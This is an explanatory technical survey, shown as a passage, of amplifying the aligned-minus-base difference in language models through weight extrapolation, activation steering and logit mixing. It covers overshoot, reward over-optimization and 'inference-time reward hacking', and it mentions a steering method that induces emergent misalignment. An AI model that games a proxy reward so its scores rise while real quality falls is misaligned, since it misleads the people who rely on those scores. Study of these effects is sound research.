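# When amplifying an alignment direction overshoots, across weights, activations and logits

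## Three ways to amplify the difference between an aligned and a base model

Alignment training teaches a language model to give responses that people prefer. Amplifying an alignment direction means taking the difference between the model before and after this training and adding more of it than the training did. Researchers have amplified the difference in a model's weights, internal activations and output logits, and in each case a single number sets the amount. A moderate amount can improve the model without further training, but too much can make it write nonsense. The largest useful amount depends on the model, where the difference is added and which quality someone wants to improve.

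### Basic terms

A language model is a large neural network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its weights are numbers, usually billions of them, that are adjusted during training and then stay fixed. Its activations are the numbers its layers compute anew for each input. The last step produces a logit, or raw score, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The next token is then chosen using those probabilities.

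*Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo et al., 2024) describes the usual way to produce an aligned model. Developers pretrain a network on a large body of text, fine-tune it on demonstrations of good responses, and then collect human judgements about which of two responses is better. They either train a reward model on these judgements and use reinforcement learning to raise the language model's reward, or train the language model on the judgements directly. Many papers use "base model" for the raw pretrained network. Here it means the model just before the preference stage, usually one fine-tuned only on demonstrations, and the aligned model is the same model just after that stage.

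Preference training normally includes a penalty for moving too far from the base model, with distance measured by the KL divergence. A response's log-ratio is its log-probability under the aligned model minus its log-probability under the base model. The KL divergence is the average log-ratio over responses generated by the aligned model, and it is zero only when the two models give the same probabilities. The model barely changes under a heavy penalty, but under a light one it can drift towards responses that score well with the reward model but are incoherent or off topic. Finding a good setting by retraining takes a lot of compute, and Liu and colleagues proposed their form of amplification partly as a way to search for one with less.

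### Weights

The weight version works on the model's parameters, written θ:

θ = θ_base + λ(θ_aligned − θ_base)

The coefficient λ controls the amplification. The formula gives the base model at λ = 0, the aligned model at λ = 1, and a blend of the two in between. Setting λ above 1 moves the weights past the aligned model along the same straight line, which is called weight extrapolation.

The arithmetic goes back to *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022), which subtracted a pretrained model's weights from those of the same model after fine-tuning and called the result a task vector. In one experiment, fine-tuning GPT-2 Large on toxic comments raised its share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting the resulting task vector from the original model lowered that model's share from 4.8% to 0.8%. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts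 ordinary text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. A random vector of the same size changed neither toxicity nor perplexity.

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, applied the idea to preference training. They observed that a blend of a base and an aligned model usually scores somewhere between the two. An aligned model might therefore be a blend of the base model and a better model that nobody had trained, which extrapolation would recover. They searched for this better model with λ between 1.1 and 1.5. The result is a single ordinary model that needs no extra compute to run, but making it requires both sets of weights, and the developers of Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen, among others, had released only the final set. Zheng and colleagues also warn that the difference between the weights contains whatever else the training taught, such as a bias towards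 long answers, and that extrapolation amplifies this too.

### Activations

The activation version leaves the weights alone and edits the computation while the model runs:

h′ = h + s·v

Here h is a vector from the residual stream, which holds one vector for each position in the text. Each layer of the transformer reads from this vector and writes to it. *VIAS* (2026) describes the stream as the representation from which the model chooses its next token. The steering vector v points towards some trait, and the steering strength s sets how far to push h in that direction.

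Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced this method as activation addition in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. They ran a pair of contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", through a model, recorded the activations at one layer, subtracted one set from the other and added a multiple of the result while the model processed a new prompt. The model then gave an affectionate continuation to a sentence that began with hatred. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes a common successor, contrastive activation addition, which averages the difference over many pairs and adds it at every token position during generation. According to *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026), the most widely used kind of steering vector is the difference between the mean activations of two contrasting sets of prompts.

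Most steering vectors come from contrasting prompts or responses within one model, so they are related to the aligned-minus-base difference but not the same as it, even when they are labeled "alignment" vectors. For example, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fits a direction that separates a single model's answers under an aligned system prompt from its answers to the same user prompts under a malicious one. This direction records how one model behaves under opposite instructions. It may overlap with what preference training changed, but the method does not guarantee that.

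Turner and colleagues tabulated the sources of intervention vectors but had no example of activation vectors built from fine-tuning differences. At least one later paper fills that gap. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) ran a base model and its fine-tuned version on identical prompts, averaged the difference in their activations and injected that average into the base model. It used narrow fine-tuning and studied misalignment, so its vector points in the opposite direction from an alignment vector, but the same method would work with an aligned model.

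Even then, adding a steering vector would differ from weight extrapolation. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu et al., 2026) describes both as changes to one layer of the network. Adding a multiple of a weight change ΔW shifts the layer's output by that multiple of ΔW·h, which varies with the input h. Adding a steering vector amounts to changing the layer's constant term, which shifts the output by the same amount for every input.

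### Logits

The logit version mixes the outputs of two models each time a token is due:

z = (1−λ)·z_base + λ·z_aligned

This is the same as z_base + λ(z_aligned − z_base), so λ = 0 gives the base model and λ = 1 gives the aligned model, as in the weight formula. Suppose the next token can only be "Sorry" or "Sure", the base model gives each a 50% chance and the aligned model gives "Sorry" 80%. Each increase of 1 in λ then multiplies the odds of "Sorry" by four. They are 1 to 1 at λ = 0, 4 to 1 at λ = 1, 16 to 1 (94%) at λ = 2 and 64 to 1 (just over 98%) at λ = 3.

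Liu and colleagues use this formula, which approximates the effect of retraining with the KL penalty divided by λ. They illustrate it with a request for instructions on making a fake credit card. At λ = 0 the model gives the steps. At λ = 1/6 it says it doesn't support crime and then offers a general overview, and at λ = 1 it advises against the idea and warns of the legal consequences. At λ = 10 it still condemns the idea, but words run together and the sentence starts to become incoherent. The method runs both models for every token, which doubles the time and memory required.

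Researchers use the same arithmetic with other pairs of predictions, and we can call this family of methods guidance decoding. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) introduced classifier-free guidance for image generators, which contrasts a model's prediction given a label, such as a dog breed, with its prediction given no label. More guidance produces more faithful but less varied images. *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2023) applies the idea to text by contrasting a language model's predictions with and without its prompt.

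*Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method of that name, which subtracts the log-probabilities of a small "amateur" model from those of a large "expert". The raw difference can favor absurd tokens. In one context, the expert gave the token "NetMessage" a probability of only 3 in a billion, but the amateur's probability was so much lower that this token had the largest difference. The method therefore includes a plausibility rule, which discards every token whose probability under the expert is less than a tenth of the top token's. Contrastive decoding compares models of different sizes, and classifier-free guidance compares different inputs, so results from either apply to aligned-minus-base amplification only by analogy.

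### Converting the coefficients

Some papers measure the coefficient from the base model, as λ does, and others measure only the excess beyond the aligned model. Zheng and colleagues write the extrapolated weights as θ_aligned + α(θ_aligned − θ_base), which equals θ_base + (1+α)(θ_aligned − θ_base), so α = λ − 1. *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (O'Brien and Lewis, 2023) multiplies the expert's logits by 1+β and subtracts β times the amateur's. If the expert is the aligned model and the amateur is the base model, β also equals λ − 1.

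| Work | Where the difference goes in | Symbol | Value in terms of λ | Setting with no amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilharco and colleagues | weights | λ | λ | 1 |
| Zheng and colleagues | weights | α | λ − 1 | 0 |
| Liu and colleagues | logits | λ | λ | 1 |
| O'Brien and Lewis | logits | β | λ − 1 | 0 |
| Ho and Salimans | an image model's noise estimates | w | λ − 1 | 0 |
| *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* | logits | γ | λ | 1 |

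Papers use the same letter for different quantities. *GATS* (2024), a work on language-conditioned agents, uses λ for the excess over 1, so its setting of 0.5 is 1.5 on the scale used here. The original contrastive decoding ranks tokens by the difference alone, which corresponds to no finite λ. O'Brien and Lewis show that this ranking is the limit as their β grows without bound. In many alignment papers, including that of Liu and colleagues, β is the weight of the KL penalty during training.

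Converting the coefficients to a common notation does not make equal values equally strong. The weight and logit methods give the same model at λ = 0 and at λ = 1, but they can give quite different models at λ = 1.5 because a network's outputs are not linear in its weights.

### Why steering strength has no natural unit

The steering strength s has a fixed meaning only at s = 0, where nothing changes. The effect of s = 1 depends on the length of the vector v, which depends on the examples, the layer, the model and any rescaling by the researcher. In *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), one steering protocol needed coefficients of 8 to 14 in a Llama model and 200 to 1,200 in a Gemma model. The gap came mainly from different conventions for scaling the vectors and had little to do with how easily either model could be steered.

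Activations also vary in length. *Angular Steering* (2025) reports that this length, called the norm, grows exponentially with depth in every model tested, because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. A steering vector large enough to overwhelm an early layer may therefore have little effect on a late one. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) adds that the norm grows with model size, and that researchers still conventionally report raw coefficients.

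A better practice is to report the push as a fraction of the activation norm. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, defines this relative strength as

η = ‖s·v‖ / r

where r is the average norm of the unsteered residual stream at the chosen layer. If v has length 20, s is 2 and r is 200, then η is 0.2. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, go a step further and scale the push to the norm of each token's own activation. There is some evidence that η captures what matters. Across 56 steering settings in four models, Raj found a rank correlation of 0.82 between η and the loss of accuracy in predicting ordinary Wikipedia text.

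Even so, η = 1 is not equivalent to λ = 1. In the vision-language model behind *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), residual norms at the steered layers ranged from about 244 to 391, while the differences between classes of examples had norms of only 33 to 59. A push of one full residual norm would have been about seven times as large as those differences, and the researchers rejected that unit because they expected it to produce degenerate text. With a vector made by subtracting a base model's activations from an aligned model's, s = 1 would have a clearer meaning, since it would add the average shift that training caused at that layer. It still would not reproduce the aligned model, because that shift varies by input.

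### Monotone, optimum and overshoot

To find out how far amplification helps, researchers run a sweep, scoring the model at each of a series of coefficients. A measure is monotone over a stated range if it never falls as the coefficient rises. The target measure is the quality that someone wants. It may differ from the proxy measure, which is the score that the method increases. For instance, a reward model's score is a proxy for what people would prefer. The optimum is the coefficient at which the target measure peaks, and any coefficient beyond it is an overshoot.

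These terms only make sense for a named measure, because the same amplification can overshoot on one benchmark and keep helping on another. O'Brien and Lewis varied the strength λ of the contrast between a 65-billion-parameter expert and a 1.5-billion-parameter amateur. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, accuracy was 51.0% with no amplification (λ = 1), 57.7% at 1.25, 56.8% at 1.5 and 44.6% at 2. The optimum on this coarse grid is 1.25, and λ = 2 overshoots enough to do worse than no amplification. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, the same expert's accuracy rose from 84.2% at λ = 1 to 87.4% at 1.5 and 88.0% at 2, so the effect was monotone over the values tried. The optimum also varies with the model. On GSM8K, the three smaller experts all peaked at λ = 1.5.

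A trait can also grow stronger while the answers get worse. Xu and colleagues separate preference, the leaning towards a wanted trait, from utility, the ability to give a coherent and relevant answer with or without that trait. For each question they wrote one answer with the trait and one without. Preference is the log-probability of the first minus that of the second, and utility is the log-odds that the model gives either of them. They then varied the strength of steering vectors and weight changes in two models of 7 and 9 billion parameters. Preference rose in a nearly straight line at first, changed trend and then levelled off. Utility peaked close to zero strength and declined on both sides. Their utility score is narrow, since a sensible third answer would lower it, but the two curves still have different shapes over the same range of strengths.

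A target measure has to combine preference and utility, because tracking preference alone would lead to ever stronger steering and tracking utility alone would lead to almost none. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering, Xenos and colleagues take the harmonic mean of how well the output expresses the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is. A harmonic mean approaches zero when any one of its parts does, so this score falls once the text becomes incoherent, however strongly it expresses the concept.

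## Theory for log-probabilities: what keeps rising and what turns down

Amplification has a more complete theory for logits than for weights or activations. Its idealized form, which mixes the probabilities of whole responses, is equivalent to repeating preference training with a weaker KL penalty. In this form, the average log-ratio never falls as λ rises, but the desired quality can start to fall at any point. Real systems approximate this by mixing one token at a time, and then even the average log-ratio can fall.

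### Amplification as a weaker penalty

Fix a prompt. Write y for a complete response, r(y) for its reward and β for the weight of the KL penalty. Preference training looks for the model π that maximizes

E_π[r(y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_base)

where E_π is the average over responses generated by π. The best possible choice is

π_aligned(y) = π_base(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. To check this, solve the formula for r(y) and put the result into the objective, which becomes β·log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π_aligned). Only the KL term depends on π, and it reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π_aligned.

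Taking logarithms of the same formula gives

log(π_aligned(y)/π_base(y)) = r(y)/β − log Z

The left side is the log-ratio. Since log Z is the same for every response to the prompt, the log-ratio is the reward on another scale, so it ranks the responses in the same order.

Liu and colleagues, who call their method decoding-time realignment (DeRa), then work out what training with a penalty of β/λ would have produced. Replacing β with β/λ in the solution makes the probability of y proportional to π_base(y)·exp(λ·r(y)/β). The exponential equals (π_aligned(y)/π_base(y))^λ times Z^λ, and Z^λ drops out because it is the same for every response. The result is

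π_λ(y) ∝ π_base(y)·(π_aligned(y)/π_base(y))^λ

The formula no longer contains the reward, so anyone with the two models can use it. If the developers trained with β = 0.1, λ = 2 gives the model they would have got with β = 0.05. Setting λ = 1 just gives the penalty the developers happened to choose. As λ grows, the penalty shrinks towards zero.

The derivation assumes that training found the exact optimum, which real training rarely does. A weaker result holds without this assumption, because any aligned model is the exact optimum for a reward equal to β times its own log-ratio. Amplification therefore equals training on that reward with a weaker penalty. That reward includes any mistakes the model learned, so it may differ from the one its developers wrote down.

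### Two identities

Write ℓ(y) for the log-ratio and E_λ for an average over responses from π_λ. Differentiating the logarithm of π_λ(y) with respect to λ gives

d/dλ log π_λ(y) = ℓ(y) − E_λ[ℓ]

A response gains probability while its log-ratio is above the current average and loses probability once the average has overtaken it. Now let q(y) be any measure of a response, such as its accuracy. Multiplying the expression above by q(y)·π_λ(y) and summing over all responses gives the slope of the average of q:

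d/dλ E_λ[q] = Cov_λ(q, ℓ)

If q is the log-ratio itself, the covariance becomes a variance:

d/dλ E_λ[ℓ] = Var_λ(ℓ)

The expected log-ratio never decreases as λ increases, because its slope is a variance, which cannot be negative. It stays flat only if every response has the same log-ratio. The KL divergence from the base model also keeps rising for positive λ, with a slope of λ times the same variance.

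A covariance can be positive or negative, and it depends on which responses are common at the current λ. A quality can therefore correlate positively with the log-ratio among the base model's typical responses but negatively among the responses typical at λ = 3. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) points out that the proxy improves while the true value stalls or gets worse over any range of λ where the proxy's covariance is positive and the true value's is zero or negative.

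Each measure has its own covariance, so two measures can move in opposite directions from the start. In *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025) trained one extra layer on preference data and mixed the logits computed with and without it. As they raised λ from 0 to 2 in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, rose at every step from 56.4 to 61.1. Accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems fell at every step, from 82.2% to 65.5%. The identity is only a rough guide here because they mixed token by token, but we would expect this pattern from covariances of opposite sign.

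The identities hold for each prompt separately. For a set of prompts, the slope of the average is the average of the per-prompt covariances, so a benchmark score can fall while the answers to many of its questions are still improving.

### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. A is an unhelpful reply with quality 0, B is a good answer with quality 1, and C is a persuasive falsehood with quality −1. The base model gives them probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. The aligned model gives them 0.30, 0.65 and 0.05. Training has thus halved the probability of A, multiplied that of B by about 1.7 and multiplied that of C by 5. The formula for π_λ gives these results:

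| λ | A | B | C | Mean log-ratio | Mean quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 39.0% | 1.0% | −0.20 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 30.0% | 65.0% | 5.0% | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 1.5 | 18.2% | 72.1% | 9.6% | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 10.1% | 73.0% | 16.9% | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 2.4% | 57.7% | 39.9% | 0.92 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.1% | 13.8% | 86.1% | 1.46 | −0.72 |

The mean log-ratio increases with λ throughout the table. Mean quality peaks near λ = 1.4, where the covariance between quality and the log-ratio crosses zero. This covariance falls from 0.26 at λ = 0 to 0.13 at λ = 1 and −0.22 at λ = 2. At small λ, most of the probability that moves goes from A to B, which improves quality. At larger λ, A has little probability left, and C gains probability from B.

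C wins because its odds against B triple with every unit of λ. They are 1 to 39 in the base model, 1 to 13 in the aligned model and 27 to 13 at λ = 4, and they pass even odds near λ = 3.3. As λ grows without limit, all the probability goes to the response with the highest log-ratio, however unlikely it was at first. A lower base probability delays this surprisingly little. If C's base probability were one in a hundred million instead of one in a hundred, and training still multiplied it by 5, C would overtake B at about λ = 16. Only a base probability of exactly zero, which the softmax never assigns, would prevent this at every λ. The plausibility rule in contrastive decoding explicitly sets some probabilities to zero.

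The aligned model (λ = 1) shows little sign that further amplification will overshoot. It gives the bad response one time in twenty, and mean quality is still rising with λ.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a similar example in which the proxy is off by much less. Its three outputs have true acceptabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and a flawed reward scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The worst output scores only 0.02 higher than the best, and because it is rare in the base model, reward and acceptability are positively correlated there. With a light enough penalty, optimizing the reward still moves most of the probability to the worst output. A good correlation under the base model is therefore weak evidence about what happens at large λ.

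### Why token-by-token mixing only approximates this

The exact π_λ is out of reach in practice, because working out the right probability for the next token would require a sum over every possible continuation. Liu and colleagues instead apply the formula separately at each step. For the text so far, h, and a candidate next token u, they use

π̂_λ(u | h) = π_base(u | h)·(π_aligned(u | h)/π_base(u | h))^λ / Z_λ(h)

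This is the earlier logit formula written in terms of probabilities.

Multiplying these terms along a whole response gives the same numerator as the exact mixture, but a different denominator. The exact mixture divides every response by the same constant, while token-by-token mixing divides each response by the product of the constants Z_λ(h) at the prefixes it passes through, which varies between responses. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the same argument for the related problem of raising a single model's probabilities to a power to make its output more predictable.

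The two kinds of mixing agree at λ = 0 and λ = 1, where Z_λ(h) equals 1. Above λ = 1, Z_λ(h) is at least 1 and tends to be large where the two models disagree strongly about the next token. Token-by-token mixing therefore gives too little probability to responses that pass through these points of disagreement.

The error can also be understood as each step ignoring what could follow it. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) studies powers of one model's probabilities and shows that applying the power to whole sequences favors tokens with a few very likely continuations, while applying it to each step separately favors tokens with many unlikely ones. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) proves that the two differ by one factor per token, which reflects the expected likelihood of what could follow. Nothing follows the last token, so the difference disappears there.

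A small example shows that the guarantee about the log-ratio can fail under token-by-token mixing. Suppose the first token is "a" or "b". The base model gives each 50%, and the aligned model gives "a" 40% and "b" 60%. After "b" the two models agree. After "a" there are two possible endings, and the base model gives one of them 10% while the aligned model gives it 90%. The response with the highest log-ratio is "a" followed by that ending. The exact mixture moves towards this response as λ grows, and its mean log-ratio rises from 0.72 at λ = 1 to 1.58 at λ = 2 and 1.97 at λ = 5. Token-by-token mixing moves towards "b", because "b" has the higher log-ratio at the first token. Its mean log-ratio is 0.72 at λ = 1, 0.73 at λ = 2 and 0.39 at λ = 5.

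For a fixed prefix, the average log-ratio of the next token still never falls as λ rises. But a higher λ also changes which prefixes come up, and the new ones may lead to contexts where the models hardly differ. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) derives the correct slope for the logarithm of a failure rate under token-by-token mixing. The slope is a sum over the tokens of a response, averaged over failing responses. Each token contributes its log-ratio minus the average log-ratio of the tokens that could have come next at that point. The same centred sum replaces ℓ in the covariance identity. When the measure of interest is the log-ratio itself, the result is no longer a variance and can be negative.

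The theory doesn't determine how large the error is in practice, but in Liu and colleagues' own experiments the approximation tracked retrained models fairly well, even somewhat above λ = 1.

### Reward over-optimization

The same rise and fall occurs when developers train against an imperfect reward, and researchers call it reward over-optimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using an artificial setting because collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much. They replaced the humans with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of those labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, both by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling,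 which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

The true reward rose and then fell under both methods. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, and with constants a and b fitted separately for each method, the curves were

best-of-n: d·(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d·(a − b·log d)

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b). Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula from results for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better true scores. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements in place of the true reward.

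When Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty in reinforcement learning, the true reward depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, and a penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. If this holds generally, sweeping λ can find the KL distance with the highest true reward but cannot raise the reward at any given distance. They cautioned that the finding might be sensitive to training settings. Reinforcement learning also moved the model much further in KL than best-of-n did for a similar gain, so a distance that is too far for one method may be fine for another.

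Random noise in the proxy is not enough to explain why the true reward falls instead of just rising more slowly than the proxy. Gao and colleagues show that if the true reward and the noise are independent and normally distributed, selecting for a higher proxy score always raises the expected true reward. The covariance identity gives a matching result for amplification. If quality and the log-ratio are jointly normal with a positive covariance, increasing λ shifts their means but leaves the covariance unchanged, so mean quality rises linearly without limit.

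*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) extends the point to other errors without extreme outliers, provided they are independent of quality. The paper found no sign of such outliers in the reward models it examined, so it attributes the decline Gao and colleagues observed to dependence between error and quality. The responses that a proxy overrates most may also be especially bad, as C is in the example above.

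### When quality has a single peak

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) study methods that select among sampled responses without changing the weights. They call the best setting the hacking threshold. One of these methods is a softened version of best-of-n, which picks a response at random but gives higher-scoring ones exponentially more weight. Its threshold is where the covariance between true reward and proxy rank equals zero, which is the peak condition from the covariance identity. Their algorithm finds the threshold numerically from a sample of responses that have both scores, so someone must be able to measure the true reward at least once.

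They list four possible curves: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and immediate decline. Their theorem rules out curves with more than one turn for any bounded true reward, but this is too strong. The curve turns twice if we add a fourth response, D, to the example, with quality 1, a base probability of one in ten billion and an aligned probability 50 times higher. D is too rare to matter at first, so mean quality still peaks near λ = 1.4, then falls to about −0.9 near λ = 6. After that, D replaces C as the dominant response, and mean quality reaches 0.98 by λ = 10.

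*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives the missing condition. It sorts responses by proxy score and plots the average true quality at each rank. As n increases, best-of-n quality changes direction no more often than this plot does. If average quality never falls as the proxy score rises, drawing more samples never hurts. If it rises and then falls, the best-of-n curve has at most one peak.

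Their proof uses Descartes' rule of signs, which also works for the whole-response mixture. For any quality level c, mean quality equals c exactly when the sum of π_base(y)·(q(y) − c)·exp(λ·ℓ(y)) is zero. Suppose the responses are listed in order of log-ratio, with the qualities of any ties averaged. By Descartes' rule, the number of values of λ at which the sum is zero is at most the number of times q(y) − c changes sign along the list. If quality rises and then falls along the list, there are at most two sign changes, so the curve can rise through c once and fall through it once. Since this holds for every c, the curve has at most one peak. The original example meets the condition because its qualities in order are 0, 1 and −1, but adding D makes them 0, 1, −1 and 1, so quality rises again after falling.

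Gui and colleagues also work out how true quality changes under best-of-n as n grows, when the proxy equals a bounded true quality plus an independent error. Quality keeps improving if the errors are normally distributed, but levels off if they follow a Laplace distribution, which produces large errors more often. If the errors have still heavier tails, quality eventually returns to the average for responses drawn without selection. If the proxy is noisier on bad responses than on good ones, even normally distributed errors can push quality below that average.

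Their data suggest that actual declines are uncommon, at least over a modest range. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 responses to each prompt. In 6 of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of responses by proxy score was less accurate than the responses as a whole. All six combinations involved writing code. One of these reward models did best at n = 2 and had lost 5.9 percentage points of accuracy by n = 32. With three others, any selection made the results worse. But selecting the best of 32 moves the output distribution by a KL divergence of only about 2.5, compared with about 10 at the far end of Gao and colleagues' tests, so their experiment could have missed later declines.

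The amount of preference data puts a separate limit on what amplification can gain. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analyze a simplified setting in which the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed. They prove that no policy based on M comparisons can improve on the base model by more than

σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

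where σ is the spread of true rewards, K is the KL divergence from the base model and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The bound applies however someone turns the comparisons into a policy, so it would cover an amplified model too. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter model as the source of true reward, a law of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results, both for best-of-n and for a version of the exponential reweighting that λ controls. Beyond a KL of roughly log(pM), moving further from the base model adds risk without raising the ceiling. Ten times as many comparisons extend that useful distance by only about 2.3.

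## Theory for activations and weights: small steps and large ones

The theory for activations and weights mostly covers small steps. When the steering strength s is near zero, steering should improve the wanted behavior roughly in proportion to s, while the loss of general ability grows only with s². At very large strengths, a steered transformer's output stops depending on the prompt. The usual argument for weight extrapolation is a linear approximation, so it leaves out the curvature that determines where the gain stops.

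### A linear gain and a quadratic loss

*Tradeoffs between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024) derives a lower bound on alignment and an upper bound on helpfulness. It scores each answer +1 if aligned and −1 if misaligned, and defines alignment, B, as the average score. B therefore equals the probability of an aligned answer minus the probability of a misaligned one.

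Steering changes the final hidden state, the vector from which the model computes its logits. Wolf and colleagues assume that the size of this change is proportional to s. They also assume linear separability, which means that the change raises the logit of every aligned answer by more than that of any misaligned answer. Write g for the smallest such advantage per unit of s. Each unit of s then multiplies the odds of an aligned answer by at least e^g, which gives

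B(s) ≥ tanh(g·s/2 + artanh(B(0)))

The printed theorem leaves out the 2, but its proof includes it. Tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. If g = 1 and 25% of answers are aligned at first, then B(0) = −0.5 and the bound guarantees a score of at least 0 at s = 1.1, 0.60 at s = 2.5 and 0.96 at s = 5.

The curve is nearly straight in the middle, so the guaranteed gain there is roughly linear. Near −1 the curve is flat, so the guaranteed gain is slowest for the behaviors that most need correcting. If only one answer in a thousand is aligned at first, s must reach about 7 before the bound guarantees a 50% chance of an aligned answer.

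Helpfulness is the probability of a correct answer to a question unrelated to the steered behavior. Wolf and colleagues assume that steering shifts the logits of the likely answers at random, without favoring the correct one. A two-choice question shows why the average loss is quadratic. Suppose the model gives the right answer 80% of the time, and steering shifts the logit gap between the two answers up or down by x with equal chance. The average probability of the right answer then falls by 1.2 percentage points at x = 0.5, 4.4 at x = 1 and 14.1 at x = 2. Each doubling of the shift more than triples the loss. As x grows further, the average approaches 50%, because the shift alone then determines the answer. If the model started at 20%, the same shifts would raise the average towards 50%, so steering lowers the average only on questions the model usually gets right.

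The general bound is

P(s) ≤ P(0) / [P(0) + (1 − P(0))·a·(1 + c²s²/2)]

where P is the probability of the correct answer and c measures how strongly each unit of s disturbs the logits. The factor a allows for slack in the proof and is never more than 1/2. It makes the bound higher than the true value at s = 0, so the theorem guarantees a loss only once s exceeds √2/c, and later still if a is below 1/2. The bound also has exceptions. It can fail on questions where steering happens to favor the correct answer over all its likely rivals, or all of them over it.

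### How well Llama 2 fits the bounds

Wolf and colleagues steered the pretrained Llama 2 13B towards harmless and non-racist answers, and its chat version towards harmful and racist ones. They also tested the steered models on three subjects from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The behavior scores followed S-shaped curves as steering strength varied. The probability of a correct MMLU answer peaked near zero strength, fell roughly as a parabola on both sides and approached 25%, the chance level with four options. The chat model's coding test scores also peaked near zero strength.

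A coefficient of 2.5 was enough to turn every behavior score from negative to positive. Wolf and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness at that strength as "not too great". Their fits put c between 0.33 and 0.66. According to the formula, the odds against a correct answer at s = 2.5 would be 1.3 to 2.4 times what they were at s = 0. A 50% chance of answering correctly would fall to between 43% and 30%, and a fall to 30% is a serious loss.

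The fits are better evidence for the shapes of the curves than for the bounds. Matching the alignment curves took a g of 0.5 to 3, or twice that if the fits used the formula as printed, but direct measurement of the hidden states gave only 0.1 to 0.4. Wolf and colleagues attribute the gap to the direct estimate covering the whole range of strengths, while alignment changes mostly within a narrow part of it. With the direct estimates, a model that starts at −0.5 has a guaranteed minimum score of only −0.40 to −0.05 at s = 2.5, so the theorem does not by itself predict the switch to a positive score.

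The evidence for linear separability is also weak. It comes from three harmful instructions per model and compares the average positions of two groups of tokens, although the assumption is about the groups' closest members. The groups were the tokens that were likely with steering and those that were likely without it, so some separation was guaranteed.

In the tests on harmful instructions, the curve was smooth partly because it averaged over 100 instructions. The model always chose its most likely token, so its response to each instruction flips at a particular strength, and that strength differs between instructions. The curve is therefore weak evidence of how the probabilities change for any one prompt.

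Wolf and colleagues also prove a version that allows some misaligned answers to gain from the push. Its guarantee is weaker by up to 2δ·e^(m·s), where δ is the initial probability of these answers relative to the aligned ones and m is the most they can gain on any aligned answer per unit of s. The guarantee is therefore useful only up to a maximum strength. Reducing δ tenfold raises that maximum by only 2.3/m. The persuasive falsehood in the earlier three-response example caused the same problem.

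### Tokens that rise and then fall

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) works out how steering affects individual tokens in a much simpler model. The model consists of one vector for each context and a linear map from that vector to the logits. The vocabulary splits into separate concepts, and the model has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly. The steering vector is the usual difference of means, here between contexts about the target concept and other contexts.

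In this model, steering multiplies the probability of each token u by exp(s·m(u)) and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Here m(u) is the token's average log-probability after contexts about the target concept, minus its average after the other contexts. The formula is the same as for logit mixing at a single token, with m(u) in place of the log-ratio. As s grows, each token therefore again gains probability only while its m(u) is above the current average.

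Suppose the target concept is joy and the next token has four options. "Ecstatic" has m = 3, "happy" has m = 2, "the" has m = 0 and "sad" has m = −1.

| s | "ecstatic" | "happy" | "the" | "sad" | Total for joy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 4.0% | 75.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |
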